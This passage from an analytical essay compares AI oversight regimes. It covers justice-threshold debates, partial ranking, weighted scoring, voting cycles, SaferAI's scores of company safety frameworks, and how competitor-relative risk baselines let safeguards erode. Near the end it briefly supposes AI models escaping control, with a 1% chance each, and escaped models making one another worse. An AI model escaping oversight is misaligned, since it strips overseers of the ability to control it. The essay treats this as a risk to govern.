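3. Therefore, theorists should work only with comparisons, and not with a line between just and unjust.

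Estlund calls views that do without the line "comparativism" and distinguishes two versions. Categorical comparativism denies that the line exists, so societies are only more or less just than one another. He rejects this version because it would make "slavery is unjust" meaningless. Methodological comparativism, the conclusion of the argument above, allows that there may be a line but holds that theorists should not use it. He counts Sen as a methodological comparativist because Sen never denies that some societies might be just and others unjust.

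A categorical comparativist might reply that "unjust" works like "tall". A building is tall if it is taller than most buildings, and we can say so without a theory of full tallness. Estlund objects that whether slavery counted as unjust would then depend on which societies or practices the speaker was comparing it with. If most of them were worse atrocities, it would be false to call slavery unjust. He also objects that, even with a fixed comparison group, the verdict would depend on how people have usually treated one another, yet slavery would be unjust even if most people were slaves. "Safe" may resemble "tall" a little more than "unjust" does, since people accept risks in a test flight that they wouldn't accept in an airliner. But an AI regime with an even chance of catastrophe every year would be unsafe even if every country had one just as bad.

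Some advocates would dispute the 53% figure because they think getting below a floor matters in itself. Suppose an advocate has a floor of 0.5% and values crossing it as much as removing another 2 points of risk. C's gain is then worth 3.9 points while B's is still worth 1.0, so C needs only about a 26% chance. This advocate is still choosing by comparing gains, which is consistent with the claim that comparisons are sufficient. But she couldn't have worked out C's gain without knowing where the floor was.

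### Where the comparisons come from

Estlund's objection to the three-step argument is similar. Even if people need only comparisons to choose, a theory of justice has to produce those comparisons somehow, and a line may help it do so.

Like Valentini, Estlund thinks people can make obvious comparisons without a theory. For harder ones, such as whether rampant imprisonment is more unjust than widespread state seizure of property, he thinks they have to reason from judgements they are already confident about, by looking for analogies and testing for consistency.

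Many of those judgements have the form "slavery is unjust" or "slavery is severely unjust", which implies that there is a line. A methodological comparativist has to set them aside without a good reason, since he can accept that they may be true and has no ground for thinking them less reliable than judgements of the form "X is more unjust than Y". Estlund concludes that the third step does not follow from the other two, because theorists might reach more and better comparisons if they used all the evidence they have.

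He adds that an absolute standard is sometimes easier to define than a comparison. Everyone can tell whether two people have equal amounts of something, but degrees of inequality are less clear. He compares the pair 2 and 1 with the pair 200 and 100. In both pairs the larger number is twice the smaller, but the gap is 1 in the first and 100 in the second. Knowing what perfect equality is does not settle whether the ratio or the gap matters. Similarly, in AI oversight, it is easy to state what full compliance with a licensing law is, but harder to say whether ten small unlicensed models are a worse failure than one large one.

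Estlund's argument would be stronger with a worked example in which judgements like "slavery is unjust" settle a comparison that nothing else could. He claims only that richer comparisons "may" become available. In a footnote he reports the philosopher Steve Wall's objection that a comparativist could use such judgements as evidence without developing a theory of the line between just and unjust. Estlund answers that if the judgements are valuable, a theory that organises them should make them more valuable. That seems likely if the theory is easy to develop, but Wall's approach keeps most of the benefit with much less work.

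The line between just and unjust societies can be set below perfection. On Estlund's reading, Rawls allows that a society with no injustice can be "just through and through" even if it is not the best just arrangement, because some further change would still help its worst-off members. So someone who calls slavery unjust is committed to such a line, but may have no description of an ideal society.

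Another of Sen's reasons to avoid theories of full justice is that theorists should attend to changes within reach. Estlund replies that this objection applies to remote standards, and that comparisons can be remote too. A campaigner might spend years comparing a yearly risk of 0.0001% with one of 0.0002%, though no available regime comes close to either. But a floor of 1.5% falls between A and B, and the country in the example could meet it at once.

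### From justice to safety

The probability of harm has a natural zero, but no natural threshold above zero separates safe from unsafe, so a legislature, a regulator or the public has to choose one.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered what "safe" means in a 1980 case about benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, had lowered the permitted exposure from 10 parts per million to 1, assuming that this might reduce the number of cases. According to the lead opinion, the law required OSHA to find first that the workplaces were unsafe, and "safe" did not mean "risk-free". Showing that the new limit was safer than the old one was therefore not enough. Estlund grants that comparisons may be enough for rational choice, but a law can still make an official's power to act depend on an absolute verdict.

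Estlund's argument about where comparisons come from has little force when assessors know the probabilities. If they know that B's risk is 1% and C's is 0.1%, they can subtract one from the other, and already believing that B is unsafe adds nothing to the comparison. The argument matters more when the probabilities are unknown. Hansson argues in *Safe Design* (2006) that engineers face many hazards with no meaningful probability, such as new kinds of failure and people's reactions to an untested design. Much of what could go wrong under an AI oversight regime is of this kind.

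Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis finds that the ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved, and recommends leaving them out. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. The analyst already accepts that the ship is safer with lifeboats than without, but thinks the difference is too small to justify the cost, so a comparativist can't defend the engineer's decision with that ranking alone. The engineer has no better estimate of the difference, but may be confident that a passenger ship without lifeboats is unsafe, which is the kind of judgement a methodological comparativist has to set aside.

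A verdict that a regime is unsafe can be easier to reach than a comparison. The linguist Galit Sassoon, in *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives*, observes that people can judge a neighbourhood not safe if they know it contains some big enough danger, even if they don't know what the danger is. Similarly, an assessor might call regime F unsafe because nobody has the power to shut down a model after its release, without weighing this defect against F's excellent licensing rules. The assessor would normally have to do that weighing to rank F against regime G, which has weak licensing but a working shutdown power.

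If the assessor also knows that G is safe, it follows that G is safer than F. But it is harder to establish that G is safe, since on Sassoon's analysis "safe" can mean safe in every respect, and one serious danger would refute that. If the assessor has merely found nothing wrong with G so far, the ranking doesn't follow.

The inference can also fail when experts choose different floors. Suppose one expert calls F unsafe because its yearly risk is 0.02% and her limit is 0.01%, while another calls G safe because its yearly risk is 4% and his limit is 5%. Someone who hears only the two verdicts would rank G above F, although G has 200 times F's risk. An assessor has to check that the experts applied the same floor before using their verdicts to rank regimes.

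## How are oversight regimes compared in practice?

The order of regimes D and E, one with less risk and the other with fewer wrongful refusals, depended on how much weight each criterion had. Real oversight regimes differ in more than two respects. An assessor can limit the ranking to pairs on which all the criteria agree, score each regime on every criterion and add up the weighted scores, or combine the rankings of several judges.

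### Ranking only where the criteria agree

An assessor builds the kind of partial ranking Sen recommends by listing the criteria and ordering the regimes on each one. One regime ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. If each is better than the other on some criterion, the pair stays unranked.

Suppose that a country has regime H and could replace it with D or E.

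| Regime | Yearly risk | Wrongful refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.1% | 30 |
| E | 0.5% | 10 |
| H | 0.6% | 35 |

D and E both do better than H on both criteria, so they rank above it whatever weights anyone prefers, and the country should leave H. D has less risk than E but more refusals, so the method does not rank those two or show which one the country should choose.

Two regimes can be unranked without being equally good. If D and E were equally good, cutting E's refusals from 10 to 9 would make E better than D. But the pair would stay unranked, because D would still have less risk.

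The method needs no weights, but its results depend heavily on which criteria are included. Adding a criterion can undo an existing ranking, but it can never rank a pair on which the old criteria conflicted. If each criterion were independent and equally likely to favor either of two regimes, four criteria would all favor the same regime one time in eight, and ten criteria one time in 512. Real criteria usually agree more often than that, since a well-funded regulator tends to do well on many of them at once.

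### The EU, Illinois and White House regimes

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and adds stricter duties for models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. As Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice. Signatories must send the EU AI Office a frontier safety framework, which is the company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

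Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Thompson Coburn, *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Most of the duties fall on developers with yearly revenues above $500 million (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). These developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law takes effect in January 2027, and yearly audits by independent third parties start on 1 January 2028 (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). No earlier US law required such audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate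 Frontier AI*. Developers who break the law face civil penalties, but private citizens gain no new right to sue (bill summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a single page that President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

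- internal controls that monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks that those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

The signatories add that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law. For now the accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Each company picks its own auditor. The accord has no penalty of its own, but *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) suggests that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might punish a company that breaks its public commitments.

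CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report that compares nine sets of AI rules, found four duties in nearly every one: write a safety framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. A shared duty is no reason to rank one regime above another, so a comparison has to be based on the differences.

| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | binding | binding from 2027 | voluntary |
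| Independent checking | the Act requires no third-party evaluation | yearly third-party audits from 2028 | external auditor of the company's choice |
| Sanctions | fines of up to 3% of turnover | civil penalties | none of its own |
| Coverage | more models, risks and harms than any US state law | large developers, catastrophic risks | six signatories |

SB 315 ranks above the accord on all four criteria. The Illinois law makes the audit a legal duty, while the accord includes it only as a promise, and the law covers any company that crosses its thresholds, including companies that do not exist yet.

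Neither the EU regime nor the Illinois regime ranks above the other, whichever has the heavier fines, because each is clearly ahead in one area. Illinois is ahead on independent checking, since the text of the EU's AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluations, according to CSIS. The EU is ahead on coverage. Its computing threshold is lower, its officials can designate smaller models directly, and its rules cover harms that US state bills leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

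More surprisingly, the EU regime does not rank above the accord. It is much stronger on legal force, sanctions and coverage, but the companies that signed the accord have promised an external audit, which the AI Act does not require. A regime cannot rank above another if it does worse on even one criterion. An assessor could reasonably count only third-party checks that are required by law. Neither regime would then have any, and the EU regime would rank above the accord.

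Splitting a criterion can also undo a ranking. CSIS reports that current US state bills define catastrophic risk by thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The accord has no minimum for hacking. If a model broke into one company's servers and did $1 million of damage, that would be the kind of failure the accord is meant to prevent, but the Illinois framework might not have to address that risk. An assessor who splits coverage into "which companies" and "which harms" may therefore be unable to rank SB 315 against the accord, in which case the method ranks none of the three pairs.

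The table describes Illinois as it will be in 2028. As of October 2026, nobody has to obey SB 315 yet, but the six companies have already made their promises, so a comparison of what is in operation today would give a different result.

### Adding up weighted scores

Weighted scoring lets an assessor rank every pair of regimes. The assessor gives each criterion a weight, with the weights adding up to 100%, and gives each regime points on each criterion. A regime's total score is the sum of its points multiplied by the weights.

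The scores below, out of 10, are one possible reading of the facts above. The EU and Illinois get the same score for sanctions because both can impose fines.

| | EU | Illinois | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Independent checking | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Sanctions | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Coverage | 9 | 5 | 3 |

With equal weights for the four criteria, the EU's total is (10 + 2 + 8 + 9) ÷ 4, or 7.25, but different weights could change it.

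| Weights: force, checking, sanctions, coverage | EU | Illinois | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 7.25 | 7.75 | 2.00 |
| 20%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 8.30 | 6.90 | 2.10 |
| 5%, 85%, 5%, 5% | 3.05 | 7.95 | 3.60 |

Illinois beats the accord in every row, as it must, because it has more points on every criterion. The other two pairs change places.

Some regimes change places in the ranking more easily than others when the criteria are weighted differently. Illinois leads the EU by 6 points on checking and trails it by 4 on coverage, so the EU comes out ahead only if coverage has more than one and a half times the weight of checking, and sensible people could disagree about whether it should. The accord would overtake the EU only if checking had about 79% of the total weight, with the other three criteria sharing the rest equally, and hardly anyone would defend giving checking that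 much.

This suggests a compromise between the two methods. Assessors who cannot agree on exact weights may still agree that no single criterion should have more than half the total weight. With these points, both laws rank above the accord under any weights within that limit, but the order of the two laws remains undecided. That seems a fairer summary of the three regimes than either ranking them completely or refusing to rank the EU above a voluntary one-page accord.

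Weighted scoring adds up points, so whatever the weights, a regime can make up for a very low score on one criterion with high scores on others, even where the criteria depend on one another. For example, a fine deters a company only if somebody might discover the offence. A fine of $10 million with a 1% chance of detection costs an offender $100,000 on average, while a fine of $1 million with a 50% chance costs $500,000. The regime with the larger fine gets more points for sanctions but deters less. An assessor can deal with this by scoring the expected penalty as one criterion, if anyone can estimate the chance of detection.

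### Combining several judges' rankings

Assessors often disagree about criteria and weights, so an institution may prefer to ask several judges for complete rankings and then compare each pair of regimes by majority vote. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet, whom Sen counts among the comparative theorists, discovered that this method can fail to produce a consistent ranking even when every judge's own ranking is consistent.

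In their fuller versions, the three invented regimes are A, with light rules chosen in a fair vote; B, with national licensing under elected legislatures; and C, with an unaccountable world authority. One judge cares most about safety. Another puts public control first and safety second, and ranks B above A because both are accountable and B is safer. The third wants to spare companies paperwork, so prefers A's light rules to C's single set of forms, and C's single set to B's many national ones.

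| Judge | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | C | B | A |
| Public control | B | A | C |
| Paperwork | A | C | B |

The safety and paperwork judges prefer C to B. The safety and public control judges prefer B to A. A majority should therefore prefer C to A, but the public control and paperwork judges prefer A to C. The majority's preferences are circular, so no regime ranks best.

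If the panel votes on one pair first and then sets the winner against the remaining regime, the chair can obtain any result by choosing the first pair. If C faces B first, C wins and then loses to A. If B faces A first, B wins and then loses to C. If A faces C first, A wins and then loses to B.

Giving 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second does not help here, because each regime gets 3 points. Kenneth Arrow, the economist whom Demsetz criticised, proved a more general result in 1951. With three or more options, no rule for combining the judges' rankings into one can meet all four of these conditions: it works for any rankings the judges hold, it places one option above another whenever every judge does, its ranking of any pair depends only on how the judges rank that pair, and no single judge's preferences always prevail.

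However, majority voting over three options cannot produce a circle if all the judges agree on how to rank one pair. Suppose everyone ranks SB 315 above the accord. A circle would then need one majority that prefers the accord to the EU regime and another that prefers the EU regime to SB 315. Any two majorities share at least one judge, and that judge would have to rank the accord above SB 315, which nobody does. A partial ranking that everybody accepts can therefore let majority voting settle the remaining pairs without a circle.

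Judges can also grade regimes instead of ranking them, and the panel can average the grades. Averages cannot place A above B, B above C, and C above A. But averaging assumes that one judge's 6 out of 10 means the same as another's, and a judge who uses the whole scale will have more influence than one who gives every regime between 4 and 6.

### Scoring twelve company frameworks

The largest published weighted-scoring exercise in this field covers companies' own frameworks. In a paper first released in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues of the non-profit SaferAI assessed the twelve companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Six other companies had made the same promise but had not published one.

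The researchers took their 65 criteria from an earlier proposal for AI risk management, which borrows from nuclear power, aviation and banking. The criteria fall into four dimensions of equal weight. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong, and risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and how it measures risk. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. Within each dimension, the researchers weighted the criteria by their own judgment of each one's importance.

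Each criterion has a checklist and seven possible scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework that does not mention the criterion's subject gets 0%, and one that meets "the highest possible standard" gets 100%. A firm commitment scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the dimensions and another did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

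| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
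| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median company scored 18%. A company that copied the best practice any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54% overall. This "peer ceiling" ranged from 39% for risk analysis to 75% for governance.

The first method yields fewer firm rankings from the same scores. The twelve companies make 66 pairs, and in 33 of them one company does at least as well as the other on all four dimensions and better on at least one. In the other 33, the order depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic and OpenAI each rank above nine companies whatever the weights. xAI's overall score is twice Cohere's, but xAI does not rank above Cohere under this method because Cohere does better on risk treatment. Comparing all 65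 criteria separately could only lower the number of ranked pairs.

Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI also depends on the weights. Anthropic is 14 points ahead on governance and 3 ahead on treatment, while OpenAI is 6 ahead on identification and 7 ahead on analysis. If governance had less than about 19% of the weight instead of 25%, and the other three categories shared the rest equally, OpenAI would be first.

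Some of the most worrying findings hardly affect the ranking. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Because they all did badly, the criterion does little to separate them, but this may be the most important result in the study for someone who wants to know whether any of these frameworks is good enough.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not describe what a company really does. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. They also acknowledge that their criteria test whether a commitment is present, not whether it is any good, so a company can score well for defining a danger threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Because scoring involves judgement, they published their reasons for all 780 scores so that readers can disagree. They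 also disclose that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

The scores have aged too. They describe the version of Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Other assessors reach different rankings because they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, publishes an *AI Safety Index* that covers much more than frameworks. According to Stelling and colleagues, the index has 33 indicators in six domains, and such assessments include evidence like safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies, and the institute averaged the experts' grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta and xAI a D, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek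 an F.

Google DeepMind is ahead of Meta in that index, but Meta is ahead by a point in the framework assessment. The website AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. According to Stelling and colleagues, Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments about modelling threats and monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's uses more discretionary wording. The assessments are compatible, because one company can make better promises while another publishes more safety research. But a reader who sees only a headline calling one company "safer" cannot tell which of these the assessors measured.

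### Do full marks describe an ideal?

Stelling and colleagues write that assessing frameworks "requires an ideal to measure against", and they call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. This seems to directly contradict Sen's claim that people can make comparisons without an ideal, but whether it does depends on how the calculation uses full marks.

If assessors change the definition of full marks for the overall score, the ranking stays the same. If 100% meant the peer ceiling instead of the highest possible standard, every overall score would be divided by 0.54, and companies would score much higher with the same policies. Anthropic would have about 63%, the median company 33% and Cohere 15%.

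The result is different if assessors rescale the scores against the best available score in each dimension and then take the average. Anthropic's 49% for governance becomes 65%, while OpenAI's 28% for risk analysis becomes 72%, because the best available score is lower in risk analysis than in governance.

| | Full marks are the highest possible standard | Full marks are the peer ceiling in each dimension |
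|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 63% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 64% |

OpenAI now ranks first. The official weights are still 25% each, but a point of governance counts for less than before and a point of risk analysis counts for more. Governance's effective share of the original points has fallen from 25% to about 17%.

So an ideal used to define full marks can affect a comparison by changing the weights. Assessors can prevent this by stating the trade-offs directly. They might decide that a named risk officer with the power to stop a release is worth as much as a published limit on acceptable risk. Anyone who accepts that trade-off can compare two frameworks without agreeing on what a perfect one contains. This supports Sen's side of the argument. In practice, though, a list of what good companies should do is a convenient source of criteria, and Stelling and colleagues would have found it very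 hard to write their 65 criteria without one.

A score out of 100 also encourages readers to judge a framework in absolute terms, which the method does not support. Many will take 34% as a fail, as it would be in a school exam. The study sets no pass mark and says that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation or nuclear power. The scores measure written commitments and have no known relation to the probability of harm, so 34% does not mean that Anthropic's framework removes a third of the risk, or twice as much risk as a framework with 17%.

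### Do better scores mean fewer harms?

None of these scores comes from counting harms. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and the peer ceiling could make a substantial difference to safety, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction", but they do not test that assumption. Similarly, the comparison of the EU, Illinois and White House regimes treats audits, fines and wide coverage as good without showing how much harm they prevent.

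There are decent reasons to expect some connection between scores and safety. Independent audits and clear limits on risk are normal in industries that have become much safer, and outsiders can check whether a company does what it has written down. But the connection could be weak, because a company may write a better framework just to improve its score, and a regulator may hire auditors who lack the skill to find problems.

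Catastrophes are too rare for a study of outcomes to rely on them alone. With a yearly risk of 1%, regime B has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. Regime C, with a tenth of the risk, has a 99% chance, so ten years without a catastrophe would be only slightly better evidence for C than for B. Researchers would have to count smaller and more frequent events, such as break-ins by AI systems, thefts of models or safeguards that failed in use. They would also need some reason to think that these events rise and fall with the risk of a catastrophe.

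A fair comparison of incident counts would require the same definition of an incident everywhere and a similar chance that companies report one. Suppose that 20 incidents happen under a strict regime, which learns of 90% of them, and 30 happen under a lax regime, which learns of 30%. The official figures are 18 and 9, so the safer regime appears twice as dangerous. CSIS found that reporting rules still vary, with a 72-hour deadline in New York and deadlines that depend on severity in California and the EU.

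Raw incident counts would also be unfair to the largest companies. A company with a hundred times as many users has more opportunities for incidents, and the companies with the most powerful models may have both the best frameworks and the most serious incidents. Researchers would have to adjust for use and capability. With only twelve companies, the correlation between scores and incident rates would need to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

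Following each company over time would help. SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed so that it can track changes in frameworks, and researchers could record the scores first, then see whether incidents fall after a company improves its policy. The Illinois law offers another opportunity, since audits begin a year after it takes effect and most duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Researchers could compare developers above and below that threshold, if there turn out to be enough of them.

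It will be harder to tell which regime deserves credit. The companies that signed the accord also sell their models in Europe and Illinois, so all three regimes may apply to the same model. If incidents fall in 2028, the cause might be the Illinois audits, the EU's fines, the promises made in Washington or better engineering that would have happened anyway. A safeguard that a company adds to satisfy one government usually protects its users everywhere, which leaves researchers without an unaffected group for comparison.

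## What happens when the baseline for comparison moves?

SaferAI's scores compare companies with one another at a single time. A company deciding whether to release a model usually compares the risk with the model to the risk in some other situation, called the baseline. If the baseline becomes more dangerous, a new model can pass this comparison even though the total risk is higher than ever.

### Marginal and absolute risk

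Marginal risk is how much a model changes risk relative to a baseline, while absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists several baselines a company might choose, including human performance on a task, the company's own previous model, the technology of an earlier year and a competitor's current model.

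The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack with an engineered virus would be 1% if nobody had AI models, was 1.2% with the models of 2023, and is 1.8% with the models competitors offer today. Suppose also that a company's new model would raise it to 1.9%.

| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Increase with the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 0.9 points |
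| Models of 2023 | 1.2% | 0.7 points |
| Competitors' current models | 1.8% | 0.1 points |

The absolute risk after the release is 1.9% in every row. The 0.9 points in the first row measure how far the risk has risen since before AI, and most of that rise comes from models that other companies have already released. This release would add the 0.1 points in the last row.

The main argument for using marginal risk is that a company, like the advocacy group choosing between regimes B and C, needs to know only how its options differ if its competitors' models will stay available whatever it does. Without some baseline, the company would also have to count a model as dangerous for repeating information found in every university library.

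Marginal risk is also usually easier to measure. Williams and colleagues point out that a comparison can be meaningful even when the absolute probability of a catastrophe is uncertain. Researchers can give one group of novices a model and another group only a search engine, then see which gets further with a harmless laboratory task. This shows whether the model helps, even if nobody knows how many people want to build a weapon.

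*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. To measure the absolute risk of either one, an organisation would need the right answers, which may arrive years later, cost too much or never be known. Often nobody has measured the risk of the existing process, and people call it safe by convention. The paper therefore proposes assessing the difference between the two systems directly.

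Other industries also make comparisons, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most mature safety-critical industries use a stable baseline and judge the risk that remains after safeguards by criteria set in advance. AI developers use a variety of baselines, some of which shift.

### Fixed and moving baselines in company policies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses some fixed baselines. A model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For AI research, the comparison is with how OpenAI's own researchers worked in 2024. Because these baselines don't move, a competitor's release can't stop a model from counting as dangerous.

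The baseline moves when OpenAI decides whether the safeguards on such a model are good enough, because its internal advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. A competitor's release can therefore change what OpenAI does about its own model, but not how OpenAI classifies it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons counts the expected harm beyond a baseline without generative AI. The company is more flexible on security, where its September 2025 framework allows it to protect a model less strictly if publicly available models have much the same capabilities and weaker security.

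Under Meta's framework of February 2025, whether a model counts as critically dangerous depends partly on what other models exist. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this oddly implies that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because the scenario could still occur with only the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

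### When a competitor lowers its safeguards

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own safeguards in that area. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

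The competitor clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It was still applying the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for California and EU law, has no competitor clause, but it doesn't replace the older framework, since OpenAI describes its practices in the two together.

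Anthropic's position has changed more. Its first policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, expressly to avoid a race to the bottom, and allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024, Anthropic made the exception much broader. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, arguing that this would add only a small amount of risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

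In March 2025, Anthropic still summarized its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This was an absolute target with a comparative exception. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Version 3.4, issued in July, still included an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

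A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others carry on, the most capable models will come from less careful companies, and the world may be no safer. But if every leading company reasons this way, none of them will pause, even if they would all prefer a general pause to a race.

The competitor clauses depend on the claim that lowering safeguards can leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues think a company would struggle to establish this. It would need to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker and that total risk won't rise. Capability is hard to assess even in a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Judging a competitor's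 safeguards is harder still, because many are confidential or invisible from outside.

Even with perfect information, the claim holds for deliberate misuse only if bad actors know about the competitor's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose that 100 would-be attackers know of a famous model that refuses to help them, and 40 of them also know of an obscure one that will help. If the famous model's developer removes its safeguards because the capability is "already available", the number who can get help rises from 40 to 100. The claim also requires that the two models be no more useful together than apart, which Williams and colleagues consider unlikely.

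The harm from accidents grows with the number of users. Suppose an unguarded chatbot seriously harms one user in a million. A competitor with 20 million users harms 20 people. If a company with 200 million users copies it, the total rises to 220, although the second chatbot is no more dangerous per user than the first. For loss of control, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%, and Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might make one another worse.

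They also describe a case from tort law in which marginal risk gives the wrong answer. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Precautions at any one mine would have made no difference, so each mine's marginal effect is zero, even though the combined exposure killed the worker. Some courts hold every owner liable in such cases.

### How small increases add up

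A company might allow a release only if it adds no more than 5% to the existing risk. If the baseline is always the latest model on the market, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and the increases compound. After n releases that each add the full 5%, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times its starting level. The table starts from regime B's yearly risk of 1%.

| Releases | Multiple of the original risk | Yearly risk |
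|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05% |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.28% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.63% |
| 20 | 2.65 | 2.65% |

Every release passes a test that looks only at the latest increase, so a company using that test has no reason to treat the ninth release differently from the first. A government with a floor of 1.5%, however, would find that the ninth release had crossed it. Ten companies that each release two models a year would reach twenty releases in one year.

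The calculation assumes that every release uses its full allowance. If ten releases each raised the risk by 5% and ten others each cut it by 5%, the risk would end slightly below where it started. Better safeguards could produce such cuts, but the test doesn't require them, and a company under commercial pressure has a reason to use its full allowance.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes two baselines for measuring the risk a model adds. A "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It warns that with post-AI baselines, every model can look safe while the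 cumulative risk becomes unacceptable.

Williams and colleagues distinguish this slow accumulation from a sudden collapse, in which one company abandons its safeguards and the others follow. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer limits such a collapse, but the least careful company sets that limit. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and the weakest competitor's score fell from 60 to 20, a company with this rule could drop to 21. It would still have to show that overall risk had not meaningfully increased, so how far it could drop would depend on how strictly it interpreted "meaningfully".

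### Older rules that compare the new with the old

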